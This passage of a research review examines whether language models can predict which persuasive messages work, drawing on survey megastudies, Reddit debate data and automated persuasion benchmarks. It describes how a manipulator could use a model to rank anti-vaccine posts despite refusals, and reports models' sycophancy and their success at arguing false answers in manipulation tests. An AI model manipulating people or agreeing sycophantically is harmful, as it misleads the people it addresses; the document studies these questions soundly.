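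Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for anti-vaccine propaganda, so GPT-4 would probably refuse to write these posts. The test shows that it will still predict which existing posts would do the most damage. Refusing to write more posts does little to stop a manipulator, who can collect hundreds of sceptical ones from social media but lacks a cheap way to find out which ones work.

Providers would find it hard to close this gap by reading requests. In a simulation, the prompt contains a person's profile, a post and a question about vaccination, and a health agency deciding which rumour to answer first would send exactly the same prompt. A provider could refuse all such requests, which would also take the tool away from the agency, or it could try to judge users by what else they do. Neither would affect people who run a model on their own machines. In the *Nature* version, the correlations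 on the main archive stayed high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without a provider's filters. That result is for the 70 survey experiments, and the result for vaccine posts might have been different, but there is no obvious reason why an open model should be good at one and bad at the other.

How much a manipulator would gain from all this depends on how well he could choose without any help.

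### How well people do it

Professionals who choose political messages for a living are bad at predicting which ones will persuade. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested 172 messages on 21 issues, including legal marijuana, student debt and border security. Organisations and politicians had used these messages in voter guides and on social media. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

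They then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict the effects. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Professionals who had long experience or called themselves experts on the issue did no better than the other professionals.

The practitioners' poor showing may be partly due to noise in the measured effects. The trial produced 67,215 answers, which is fewer than 400 for each of the 172 messages even if nobody had been in the control group. If the answers are about as noisy as a yes-or-no vote, each message's average has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the messages also vary as little as the campaign advertisements did, even someone who knew every true effect would score a raw correlation somewhere between 0.1 and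 0.5. So the practitioners' result doesn't prove that they know nothing, and it can't be fairly compared with GPT-4's 0.47, which comes from different messages measured with different precision. A fair comparison would have GPT-4 and the practitioners forecast the same messages.

The comparison between practitioners and the public is more reliable, because both groups faced the same messages and the same noise. The practitioners' one advantage was that they expected messages to have smaller effects than the public did. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners did not predict meaningfully better.

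That one advantage may also explain why another study seems to disagree. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages promoting masks would do against a baseline message. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although all three groups overestimated the effects. When a message does almost nothing, as many of these did, whoever expects least is most accurate in percentage points, whether or not they can tell a good message from a bad one. Experts who have seen many disappointing trials have learned to expect little. That can help a council set a printing budget, but not choose between leaflets.

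People's forecasts look better when researchers average them. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied forecasts for 100 research projects and found that the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect, though too large. Expertise in the field again didn't help, academics were only slightly better than other people, and forecasters who were more confident were less accurate. They also found some people who did well again and again. Pooling 100 projects makes this closer to the across-study test, which is easier, but averaging matters as well. If each of $n$ forecasters correlates with the results at $r$, and any two of them correlate with each other at $\rho$, their average correlates with the results at

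$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With $r$ and $\rho$ both at 0.1, each person's forecasts are barely better than guessing, but pooling a hundred people's forecasts gives 0.30. This is how individuals can do so badly while pooled experts reach 0.25 on the megastudies. A campaign manager who relies on his own judgment is a single forecaster, so a model that roughly matches the pooled experts would probably beat him.

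Another way to rank drafts is to have readers rate how persuasive they find each one. The essay *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) rejects the usual evidence for this method because it consists of correlations across people instead of across messages.

In two pretests early in the pandemic, reported in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated many short public health messages, and several came out as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups of people. All four raised people's intentions to follow the guidelines compared with seeing no message, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message. One message, which appealed to reciprocity, did better than the standard message at first, but the advantage disappeared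 when the researchers tested it again about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. They suggest that the first result was a false positive or that people had made up their minds about the virus in the meantime.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If someone pastes in ten leaflets and asks which is the most persuasive, the model may rate how persuasive each one sounds, which is the measure that failed here. Simulating the same people with and without each leaflet at least asks the model to estimate the leaflet's effect.

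If neither experience nor theory nor readers' ratings can reliably identify the most persuasive message, a trial is worth paying for. In simulations, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues found that a campaign would do best to spend over 10% of its media budget on testing advertisements. Yale University quotes Kalla recommending survey experiments over gut feeling. A model with a within-study correlation of around 0.4 wouldn't replace these trials, but it could choose which drafts to test, which people currently do badly.

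### Forecasting what people do

Chen and colleagues report 78% accuracy, the most optimistic result on field experiments. This is compatible with the drop from 0.47 in survey megastudies to 0.27 in field megastudies, because the 78% is for a much easier task.

The researchers started from 6,544 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, and narrowed them down to 276 that reported a field experiment. They used Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's set-up and conclusions. A manual check removed 377 conclusions that made no sense or weren't in the papers, nearly a quarter of the total, and left 1,261. For each of these, Claude wrote two false alternatives. If a paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model then read the set-up and picked one of the three,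 20 times for each conclusion. Its accuracy is the share of correct picks.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked first which factors matter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would get 33%, so the models clearly had some predictive ability. But they forecast only the direction of an effect. Where a conclusion included a number, the researchers removed it, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". All ten of the council's leaflets probably raise support for the charge, and a model could predict that correctly for each one without helping the council choose which to print.

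A fairer baseline would also be higher than 33%. Researchers mostly run field experiments on things that somebody expects to work, and the model is given the treatment and the outcomes the team was looking at. A forecaster who always picked the outcome the designers hoped for might do well without any insight into people.

Some of the results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. The version tested had a training cutoff of October 2023 and was most accurate on papers from 2024, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it wasn't relying on memory. This is weak evidence, because economists usually circulate drafts long before journal publication. Many of the 2024 papers were probably online, with their results in the abstract, well before the cutoff.

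The models got 71% of conclusions right nearly every time and 18% wrong nearly every time, with few in between. Most of their mistakes were therefore consistently wrong predictions about how people behave, which asking again would not fix. The answers would not warn the user either, since twenty repetitions would agree with each other.

It would help to know in advance which conclusions these are. Chen and colleagues point to ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their regressions support this only weakly. None of these topics made a significant difference by itself, only in combination with the conclusion's tone. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, did better on conclusions about ethnicity when they were positive. None of the six regressions explained more than 8% of the variation in accuracy, and the regression for the best forecaster, GPT-4o with the reasoning step, wasn't statistically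 significant as a whole.

### Headlines and click rates

Websites and advertisers produce the kind of field data a ranking test needs. In an A/B test, a site randomly shows each visitor one of two headlines for the same story and counts the clicks. Upworthy, a media site known for its headlines, ran thousands of these tests. Each one compares rival messages with the same goal and records how people behaved when they didn't know they were being studied.

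Clicks are rare, so individual tests are noisy. Suppose 3,000 people see each of two headlines and the true click rates are 1.5% and 1.3%. The standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points, larger than the gap itself, so the weaker headline would get more clicks in about one such test in four. Even a perfect forecaster would then seem to get a quarter of these pairs wrong, and a model that scored 60% would be right more often than its score suggests.

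An archive of thousands of tests could also be used to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on examples of the task. The model could then learn what a particular site's readers click on, including habits that no general text describes. Kolluri and colleagues report gains from training on survey answers, but the same training may not work for clicks. What a model learned about one site's readers also may not apply to another's.

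A click also doesn't show that a message persuaded anyone. A headline that holds back the point of the story may get many clicks without changing anyone's mind. For the council, click rates would show which email about the road charge people open, which is worth knowing, but not whether the email persuades them once they open it.

### Why accuracy falls outside surveys

That two-stage process is one reason for the drop in the field. People in a survey read the leaflet because they are asked to, but at home most people throw it away unread. Suppose the clean-air leaflet moves its readers by 5 points and 20% of households read it, while the emptier-roads leaflet moves its readers by 3 points but 40% read it because it has a better cover. Across the whole city, the first adds 1 point and the second adds 1.2, the reverse of the order a survey would find. A model that simulates people who have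 read the whole leaflet will produce the same wrong order as the survey.

Another possible reason is that people's actions depend on things a message can't change. Someone may be convinced that he should get vaccinated and still not find the time. Li and Ji's climate data fit this explanation, since effects on belief did not predict effects on action. But *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which combines 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, finds that messages' relative effectiveness is "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The two results may differ because these studies compare versions of the same message, while the climate experiment compared quite different interventions. The council's ten leaflets are more like versions of one message. If so, the leaflet that changes the most opinions in a survey has a fair chance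 of changing the most behaviour, at least among those who read it, and the switch from opinion to action can't explain the whole drop.

Much of the rest is probably noise. Effects shrink outside the survey, but the random variation in people's behavior does not. For the 2020 downballot advertisements, *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* confirms a conversion factor of about 100 between survey and field, so an effect of 1.51 points in the survey becomes 0.015 points in the field. If the differences between advertisements shrink by the same factor, their standard deviation falls from 0.5 points to 0.005. To measure one advertisement's effect on votes with a standard error that small, a campaign would need about 100 million people. Measuring two would take about 200 million, more than voted in the United States in 2020. Researchers can therefore check a model's ranking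 of campaign advertisements only against the survey ranking, not against votes.

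## Judging arguments against recorded votes and changed minds

Some websites record who won an argument. On debate.org, which has since closed, two users argued over a proposition for several rounds and other users voted on who was more convincing. On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" (Δ) to replies that change their minds. Researchers can therefore give a model an old exchange, ask which side or reply convinced people, and check its answer against the vote or the delta.

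Testing a model against recorded votes and changed minds takes little work because the arguments and the verdicts already exist. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, recommend it as a way to test each new model without running another experiment on people.

The drawback is that nobody assigned the arguments at random. Suppose users debate a road charge and most of the voters drive to work. The side against the charge will probably win most debates, however well the other side argues, because people tend to find their own side convincing. A model could predict the winners from what drivers usually think, even if it could not predict which arguments would persuade them. Voters also choose which debates to read, and experienced debaters may pick the side that is easier to defend.

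Comparing two replies to the same ChangeMyView post is fairer, because the poster and the opinion are the same. Luck still affects the result, since a poster may get tired before reaching one of the replies, or may give the delta to the second person to make the same point. Posters have also said they are open to persuasion, unlike most people who get a leaflet.

### Votes on political debates

Rescala and colleagues used 833 political debates from debate.org, with 4,871 votes. Voters recorded which side made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They could also answer "tie", so random guessing gets a third of the answers right.

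The researchers asked four models which side the majority of voters had found more convincing. On a smaller set of 121 debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, they also gave the models a voter's traits along with the debate and asked which side that voter agreed with afterwards. Crowdworkers did the second task too.

| Forecaster | More convincing side | Voter's position after the debate |
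|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.9% | 41.2% |
| All four models combined | 61.9% | 46.9% |
| People | 60.7% (a single voter) | 39.9% (crowdworkers) |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

GPT-4 picked the more convincing side about as well as a single voter did. The voters' score may be slightly inflated, because the majority they had to match seems to include their own votes. The other three models scored close to chance, with Llama 2 below it. Llama 2 never gave its answer in the required form, so the researchers took the first "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" that appeared in its text, which may partly explain its poor score.

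The second task hardly measures persuasion. When GPT-4 predicted voters' positions before the debate from their traits alone, it was right 42.8% of the time. When it predicted their positions after the debate and could read the whole debate, its accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Someone who supported the death penalty beforehand will usually still support it afterwards, so a forecaster can do fairly well by guessing people's opinions and ignoring the arguments. A sharper test would score only the voters who changed sides. GPT-4's lead over the crowdworkers is uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap.

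Rescala and colleagues combined all four models' answers using a simple statistical model. This helped most on voters' positions, where it did significantly better than the crowdworkers. The gain was possible because the models often disagreed. On positions before the debate, most pairs of models agreed only slightly more often than chance. However, the statistical model learned from real voters' answers, which the crowdworkers never saw, so part of the gain may come from learning which way the site's users lean.

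Some of the debates may also have been in GPT-4's training data. When the researchers prompted it with 100 excerpts, it didn't reproduce any complete debate, but they acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out the possibility.

### Replies that earned a delta

Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, tested five models on 807 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. The replies in each pair came from the same discussion, and only one had earned a delta. When given both replies together, the models tended to choose the second regardless of content. The researchers therefore had the models score each reply separately from 1 to 10 and counted the higher-scored reply as the model's choice.

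The models chose correctly in 54% to 57% of pairs without the original post and 59% to 62% with it. Random guessing would get 50%. How convincing a reply is depends partly on the opinion it answers, so a model that sees only the reply has little information to judge it by. The council should therefore tell the model what residents currently think about the road charge.

Asking the models to explain their scores didn't reliably help. Labruna and colleagues did better by having each model analyse six persuasion techniques, such as loaded wording and attacks on someone's reputation, and score the reply on each. They then trained a small neural network on other pairs from the archive to turn these scores into a choice. Accuracy rose to between 61% and 65%, and OpenAI's o3 did best at 64.5%. With 807 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences between models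 are too small to rank them reliably.

Newer models haven't solved the task. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models the replies from 3,016 matched pairs one at a time and asked whether each had changed the poster's view. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half the replies had earned a delta, these values correspond to accuracies of 54% and 59%.

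The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models accepted an argument. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as the poster, it accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted 24% and 17%. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 54% as the poster and 53% as an observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them.

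GPT-4 also answered as a reader when it forecast the survey experiments, so the same tendency to say yes may be one reason it overestimated the effects there. The council would do better to ask a model which of two leaflets works better than to ask whether one of them works, since this tendency affects its judgment of both.

Forecasting a discussion before it ends was harder still. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, cut ChangeMyView discussions off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely a delta was. Both did worse than a forecaster who gives every discussion a probability equal to the overall share that end in a delta. Adjusting the models' probabilities with a small amount of data removed most of the gap, but they still did slightly worse.

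### What sways posters and what sways models

Chen and colleagues also compared the replies that persuaded posters with those that persuaded the models. Both favoured longer replies and replies with links. They differed most clearly on novelty. Replies that used different words from the post were more likely to persuade the poster (odds ratio 1.15, where 1 means no relation) but less likely to persuade the models (0.91). Posters were also slightly more receptive to assertive words such as "certainly", which made no reliable difference to the models.

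Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters, compared with 24% of the models on average. This evidence is weaker because they made up only 1% of replies, about 60. Appeals to credibility mostly persuaded the models more often than posters. Replies that combined credibility with logic and emotion persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of the models. This comparison is more reliable because such replies made up 15% of the total.

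Chen and colleagues also describe models as more responsive than posters to formatting, such as bullet points, but their figures don't support a difference, with odds ratios of 1.05 for the models and 1.06 for the posters. Only the models' ratio was statistically significant, probably because that analysis pooled the judgements of eight models and so had much more data.

If these patterns hold for leaflets, a model would tend to undervalue a new argument and overvalue one that repeats the reader's terms and cites an expert. The patterns don't show that adding novelty would make a leaflet more persuasive, because people who raise new points may also be better writers. Freeborn and colleagues found that conceding a point was the reply feature that best predicted a delta, while challenging the poster's assumptions went with fewer deltas. Here too the cause is unclear, because people may concede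 more readily when a discussion is already going well, as in Jiang and Wang's negotiation example. A forecaster could still use the pattern, but a writer couldn't rely on it to make a leaflet more persuasive.

### When models stand in for readers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, measured changes of mind more directly in an April 2024 study. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and their average shift was its persuasiveness score. Participants didn't choose what to read, so the study avoids the self-selection of debate.org.

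The company also tried using models in place of the readers, but the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". The company suggests that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. The second explanation fits Chen and colleagues' results.

Anthropic doesn't give a figure for the correlation, and with only three readers per argument it could be low even for a good forecaster. Most participants moved by one point or not at all. Suppose the shifts of any two people who read the same argument correlate at 0.2. The average of three readers would then correlate with the argument's true persuasiveness at

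$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.2}{1 + 2 \times 0.2}} \approx 0.65$$

A perfect forecaster would score 0.65 on average, and one with a noise-adjusted correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.33. So Anthropic's finding is a reason to doubt that models can replace readers, but it doesn't show that the models' scores contain no information.

### Why these scores look worse than the survey results

An accuracy of 60% sounds much worse than GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 on the survey experiments. Part of the difference is that the survey results average many people's answers, while a delta is one person's decision. Suppose one reply would convince 30% of people who hold the poster's opinion and another would convince 20%. If exactly one of them convinces a particular poster, and the two outcomes are independent, it is the better reply 63% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew both percentages would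 get only 63% of such pairs right.

Votes on debates are only slightly less noisy. The 833 debates received 4,871 votes, an average of about six each. If 60% of all possible voters would prefer one side and there are no ties, a forecaster who always picked that side would match the majority of a five-person panel in only 68% of debates.

Labruna and colleagues' archive also matches each successful reply with an unsuccessful one that uses similar words, which removes many of the easy cases. GPT-4's 0.85 is a correlation across studies, so it also reflects differences between topics.

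Comparing the ChangeMyView results with the megastudies requires converting accuracy to correlation. On the same rough conversion as for the megastudies, getting 59% to 62% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 to 0.37, and 64.5% corresponds to 0.44. GPT-4 reached 0.27 in the field megastudies and 0.47 in the survey ones, so the ChangeMyView results are roughly what one would expect from those studies. The comparison is only approximate because a yes-or-no delta doesn't follow a bell curve.

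Nobody knows how much better a model could do on ChangeMyView, because each reply has only one decision from one poster. Chen and colleagues found that models' judgments match each other more than they match posters' decisions, and interpret this as a sign that models share their own way of judging arguments. But accurate models would show the same pattern if posters' decisions were noisy. The results on novelty are better evidence that models and posters judge arguments differently, because random noise in posters' decisions wouldn't lead models to rate the opposite kind of reply more highly than posters do.

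### Automated tests of persuasion

Developers want to measure how persuasive their models are without recruiting people, so many tests use another model as the audience or the judge. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model plays a con artist seeking a donation; in another, it argues for a false answer to a factual question; in a third, it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

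The tests mostly gave different rankings of which models were the most persuasive. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Chance can't explain much of this, because when the researchers split each of the eight tests' items in half, the two halves gave similar rankings. Among the five strongest models, the average correlation between tests was zero.

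Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, and scored zero. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34. Models also avoided tasks without openly refusing. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to argue for a false answer, it corrected the answer instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, it convinced the other model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. The five tests of honest persuasion correlated fairly well with one another (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation hardly correlated at all (0.03). With only eight tests, this difference is suggestive at best.

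These tests rank models by how well they persuade, not by how well they forecast which of several messages will work best. A model might write a good leaflet for the council but be unable to pick the best of ten, or the reverse. The comparison also can't show which test is right about people. The researchers checked the judge model against human verdicts on only one test, where it agreed with 77% of them.

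In seven of the tests the audience was a single model, GPT-4.1 mini. When the researchers repeated two of the tests with a Claude model, the rankings were similar (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83). But both audiences were models with simple prompts, and they may share faults. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after each message in a conversation with GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back toward their original view. Models with simple prompts didn't reproduce these patterns, and the choice of simulated audience affected which persuader looked best.

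Moore and colleagues built a simulated audience that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a person, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for a model with a simple prompt. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, so they are reliable only if a language model can tell how people change their minds.

A low score on a manipulation test may mean either that a model is bad at manipulating people or that it refused to try. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can measure the ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training.

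## Comparing models before and after feedback training

Testing a model before feedback training would also help show where its forecasting skill comes from. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that language models are implicit models of people because of how developers train and design them. On this view, learning to predict text may be enough to produce the skill. But the skill could also come from feedback training, since raters' judgements reflect what people find convincing.

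Most published tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because they used chat models that had already gone through feedback training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and then went through a "post-training alignment process". GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 on the survey experiments therefore reflects all of its training. So do the results for the Claude and DeepSeek models in the psychology replications, and for the chat models in most of the tests on recorded arguments.

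### Newer and larger models

Hewitt and colleagues also tested older OpenAI models on their archive, starting with a small GPT-3 model called Babbage, and found that accuracy improved across the generations up to GPT-4. The name Babbage could refer to a base model or a tuned one, so this may not be a comparison between the two kinds. *The GPT-3 Family*, an online catalogue, lists "babbage" and the later "text-babbage-001" as separate models.

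Davinci-002 and davinci-003 are also easy to confuse. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, davinci-003 had full feedback training with a reward model, while davinci-002 learned from human-written examples and highly scored model answers. So davinci-002 was not a base model either, and ratings had already helped determine its training data.

Even if Babbage was a base model, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of feedback training. GPT-4 was newer and far more capable, and it had different later training. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

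Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is a little more informative. Both models had feedback training, but GPT-3.5 failed at the forecasting task, and GPT-4 matched the experts that Lippert and colleagues consulted. Feedback training is therefore not enough to produce the skill, at least in that experiment. But the task had only six traits to tell apart, so GPT-3.5 could have scored badly by misjudging just one or two.

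The results for open-weight models in the *Nature* version don't settle the question either. "Open-weight" describes how a developer distributes a model, not how the model was trained, and developers often release both a base version and a tuned version. High correlations for an open-weight model are evidence about text prediction only if the researchers used the base version.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

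Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) directly compared models before and after feedback training, using 13 pairs. Their benchmark, *SimBench*, combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. The model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options.

The score depends on the total variation distance, which is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option for the forecast to match the actual answers. If 45% of residents support the charge and the model predicts 54%, the distance is 0.09. A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast that spreads the answers evenly over the options scores 0 on average.

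| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 19.8 |

Even without instruction tuning or feedback training, the large base models predicted people's answers better than an even spread across the options. The tuned versions did better still. Among small models, the tuned version could do worse than the base version. The tuned version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored −21.4, much worse than an even spread.

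Scores generally rose with size for both base and tuned models, but each doubling of the parameters added a roughly constant amount, so further gains require increasingly large increases in size. Letting a model reason for longer before answering didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at 40.8, dropped to 39.5 when it could reason first.

Across eight models, the scores also correlated more strongly with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), than with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer (0.71). This fits the idea that the skill comes from broad knowledge rather than from learning to please people. With so few models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the Chatbot Arena correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.94, so the difference could easily be chance.

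The gap between base and tuned versions is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues questioned them differently. For base models, they read the probability the model gave each option as the next token. They asked tuned models to write percentages, which worked better for those models than reading probabilities. Each kind of model got a suitable format, but part of the tuned models' lead may come from the difference in format.

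### Less varied answers

The tuned models' lead also depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Tuning added up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. Opinion on the council's road charge, split 40 to 60, has an entropy of 0.97, where the base versions did better. Many campaign issues divide people about as closely.

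Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the aims of the two kinds of training. Text prediction penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something that people do write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of opinion. Feedback training rewards the answers that score best. In the theory they draw on, training with a penalty for straying from the original model pushes the probability of an answer $y$ towards

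$$\pi(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before feedback training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally says "support" 55% of the time and "oppose" 45% of the time. If "support" earns 0.3 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model ends up saying "support" 96% of the time. A slight preference among raters has turned a divided public into a nearly unanimous one. Park and colleagues had earlier reported "diminished diversity-of-thought" in GPT-3.5.

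To separate the harms of tuning from its benefits, Hu and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Less varied answers lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points, while everything else about tuning raised them by 6.46 points. They attribute the gain to better instruction-following, but it would also include any advantage from asking the tuned models differently.

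The scoring rule exaggerates the base models' advantage on divided questions. Suppose the answers in a dataset are on average 0.2 away from an even split. A model that predicts 50–50 whatever the question would score 100 where people split 50–50 and −100 where they split 90–10. Base models may do well on divided questions partly because their predictions are vaguer, not because they capture disagreement better.

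This suggests one reason why chat models might get persuasive effects wrong, though none of it measures those effects. If later training squares the odds of each answer, a milder version of the sharpening in the formula, a group with 40% support looks like one with 30.8%, and a group with 45% support looks like one with 40.1%. The real effect of 5 points becomes 9.3, close to the doubling in GPT-4's forecasts. When opinion is lopsided, the same sharpening shrinks effects, so a rise from 10% to 13% becomes about 1 point.

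If this is what happens, it would have little effect on the accuracy of the council's ranking. Squaring the odds exaggerates the leaflets' effects but keeps them in the same order, provided that it applies to the average answer or to a fairly uniform audience. Comparisons between topics would be less accurate, because squaring inflates the effects on divisive questions and shrinks them on questions where most people agree.

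Chat models don't always overestimate effects. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini predicted click rates for the Upworthy headlines, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect measured in people. Clicks are rare, so an underestimate fits the sharpening explanation, but the model estimated percentages directly rather than simulating individual readers. It may instead have been unable to tell good headlines from bad ones.

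### Training on experiments instead of approval

A developer can also train a model on what participants in experiments answered, and so improve its forecasts without rewarding it for pleasing raters.

Kolluri and colleagues built the SocSci210 archive for this purpose. Its experiments come from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs studies on nationally representative samples. The researchers trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. In the supervised version, the model reads a participant's profile, the experimental text and the question, and learns to give the participant's answer.

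The main measure is how far, on average, the predicted answers would have to move to match the human distribution, as a fraction of the scale's length. These results are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 40 new experiments.

| Forecaster | Distance from human distribution (lower is better) | Accuracy on individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before this training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
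| After supervised training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| After contrastive training | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Even spread over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | n/a |

Before training, Qwen was no better at reproducing the distribution than an even spread. Supervised training cut its distance from the distribution by 26% and a smaller Llama model's by 30%. The conference abstract gives a 36% gain for Qwen, but the preprint's text and table both give 26%.

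Accuracy on individuals fell after supervised training, which can happen when a model learns how much people vary. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, always predicting the mean misses by 0.8 points on average, while drawing answers at random from that curve misses by 1.1.

Contrastive training improved individual accuracy slightly. It used direct preference optimisation, which developers also use in feedback training, but the preferences came from participants' answers instead of raters' judgements. Each pair contained one participant's answer and a different answer from somebody else in the same condition, and the model learned to favour the participant's own answer.

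Kolluri and colleagues' experiments show what survey data adds to models that developers have already tuned to follow requests. They call their starting models "base" because they are the baseline, but both are Instruct versions, so the results don't show what a model can do before that tuning.

The results are also weak evidence about treatment effects. The most striking gain, a 71% cut in distance for the Llama model, came when it trained on three quarters of the conditions and forecast the rest. But conditions in the same experiment share their outcome questions, and most messages shift the answers only slightly. For the council, a model that had learned from nine leaflets that support is usually around 44% could predict the tenth leaflet's distribution well without reading it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the models already capture how conditions change responses but misjudge the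 starting distribution. If so, the training mostly corrects an error that cancels out when researchers subtract one condition from another.

Centaur, which Hu and colleagues tested, better shows what behavioural data adds to text prediction alone. Its developers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, an archive of more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than the base model but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It kept the base model's ability to reproduce divided opinion, while the instruction-tuned version improved most where people agree. The laboratory choices in Centaur's training data differ greatly from most of SimBench's survey questions, which may have limited its gain.

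### What a clean test would need

A clean test would take one model family, save a copy after each stage of training and have every copy forecast the results of the same megastudies. The copies would include at least the base model, the version after instruction tuning and the version after feedback training. Comparing only the first and last would not separate the effect of feedback training from that of instruction tuning.

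*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, adding one training stage at a time, to study how persuasive a model's own texts are. It starts from an already tuned Llama model, so even this design doesn't include a model trained only to predict text.

The developer would have to release the weights of every copy so that other researchers could repeat the test. It would help if the training text were public, so that researchers could search it for the megastudies' results. If it isn't, the test should use megastudies published after the text was collected. The researchers should question every copy in the same ways, using both next-token probabilities and written percentages. They should report the within-study correlation and the error in percentage points, as well as how realistic the answers are.

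The test would take a lot of data. If the base model reached a within-study correlation of 0.37 and the final version 0.47, the difference would be only about two standard errors, even with all 606 effects from the *Nature* version's megastudies, assuming the two models' errors were unrelated. The comparison would be somewhat more precise in practice because both models would forecast the same effects, measured with the same noise.

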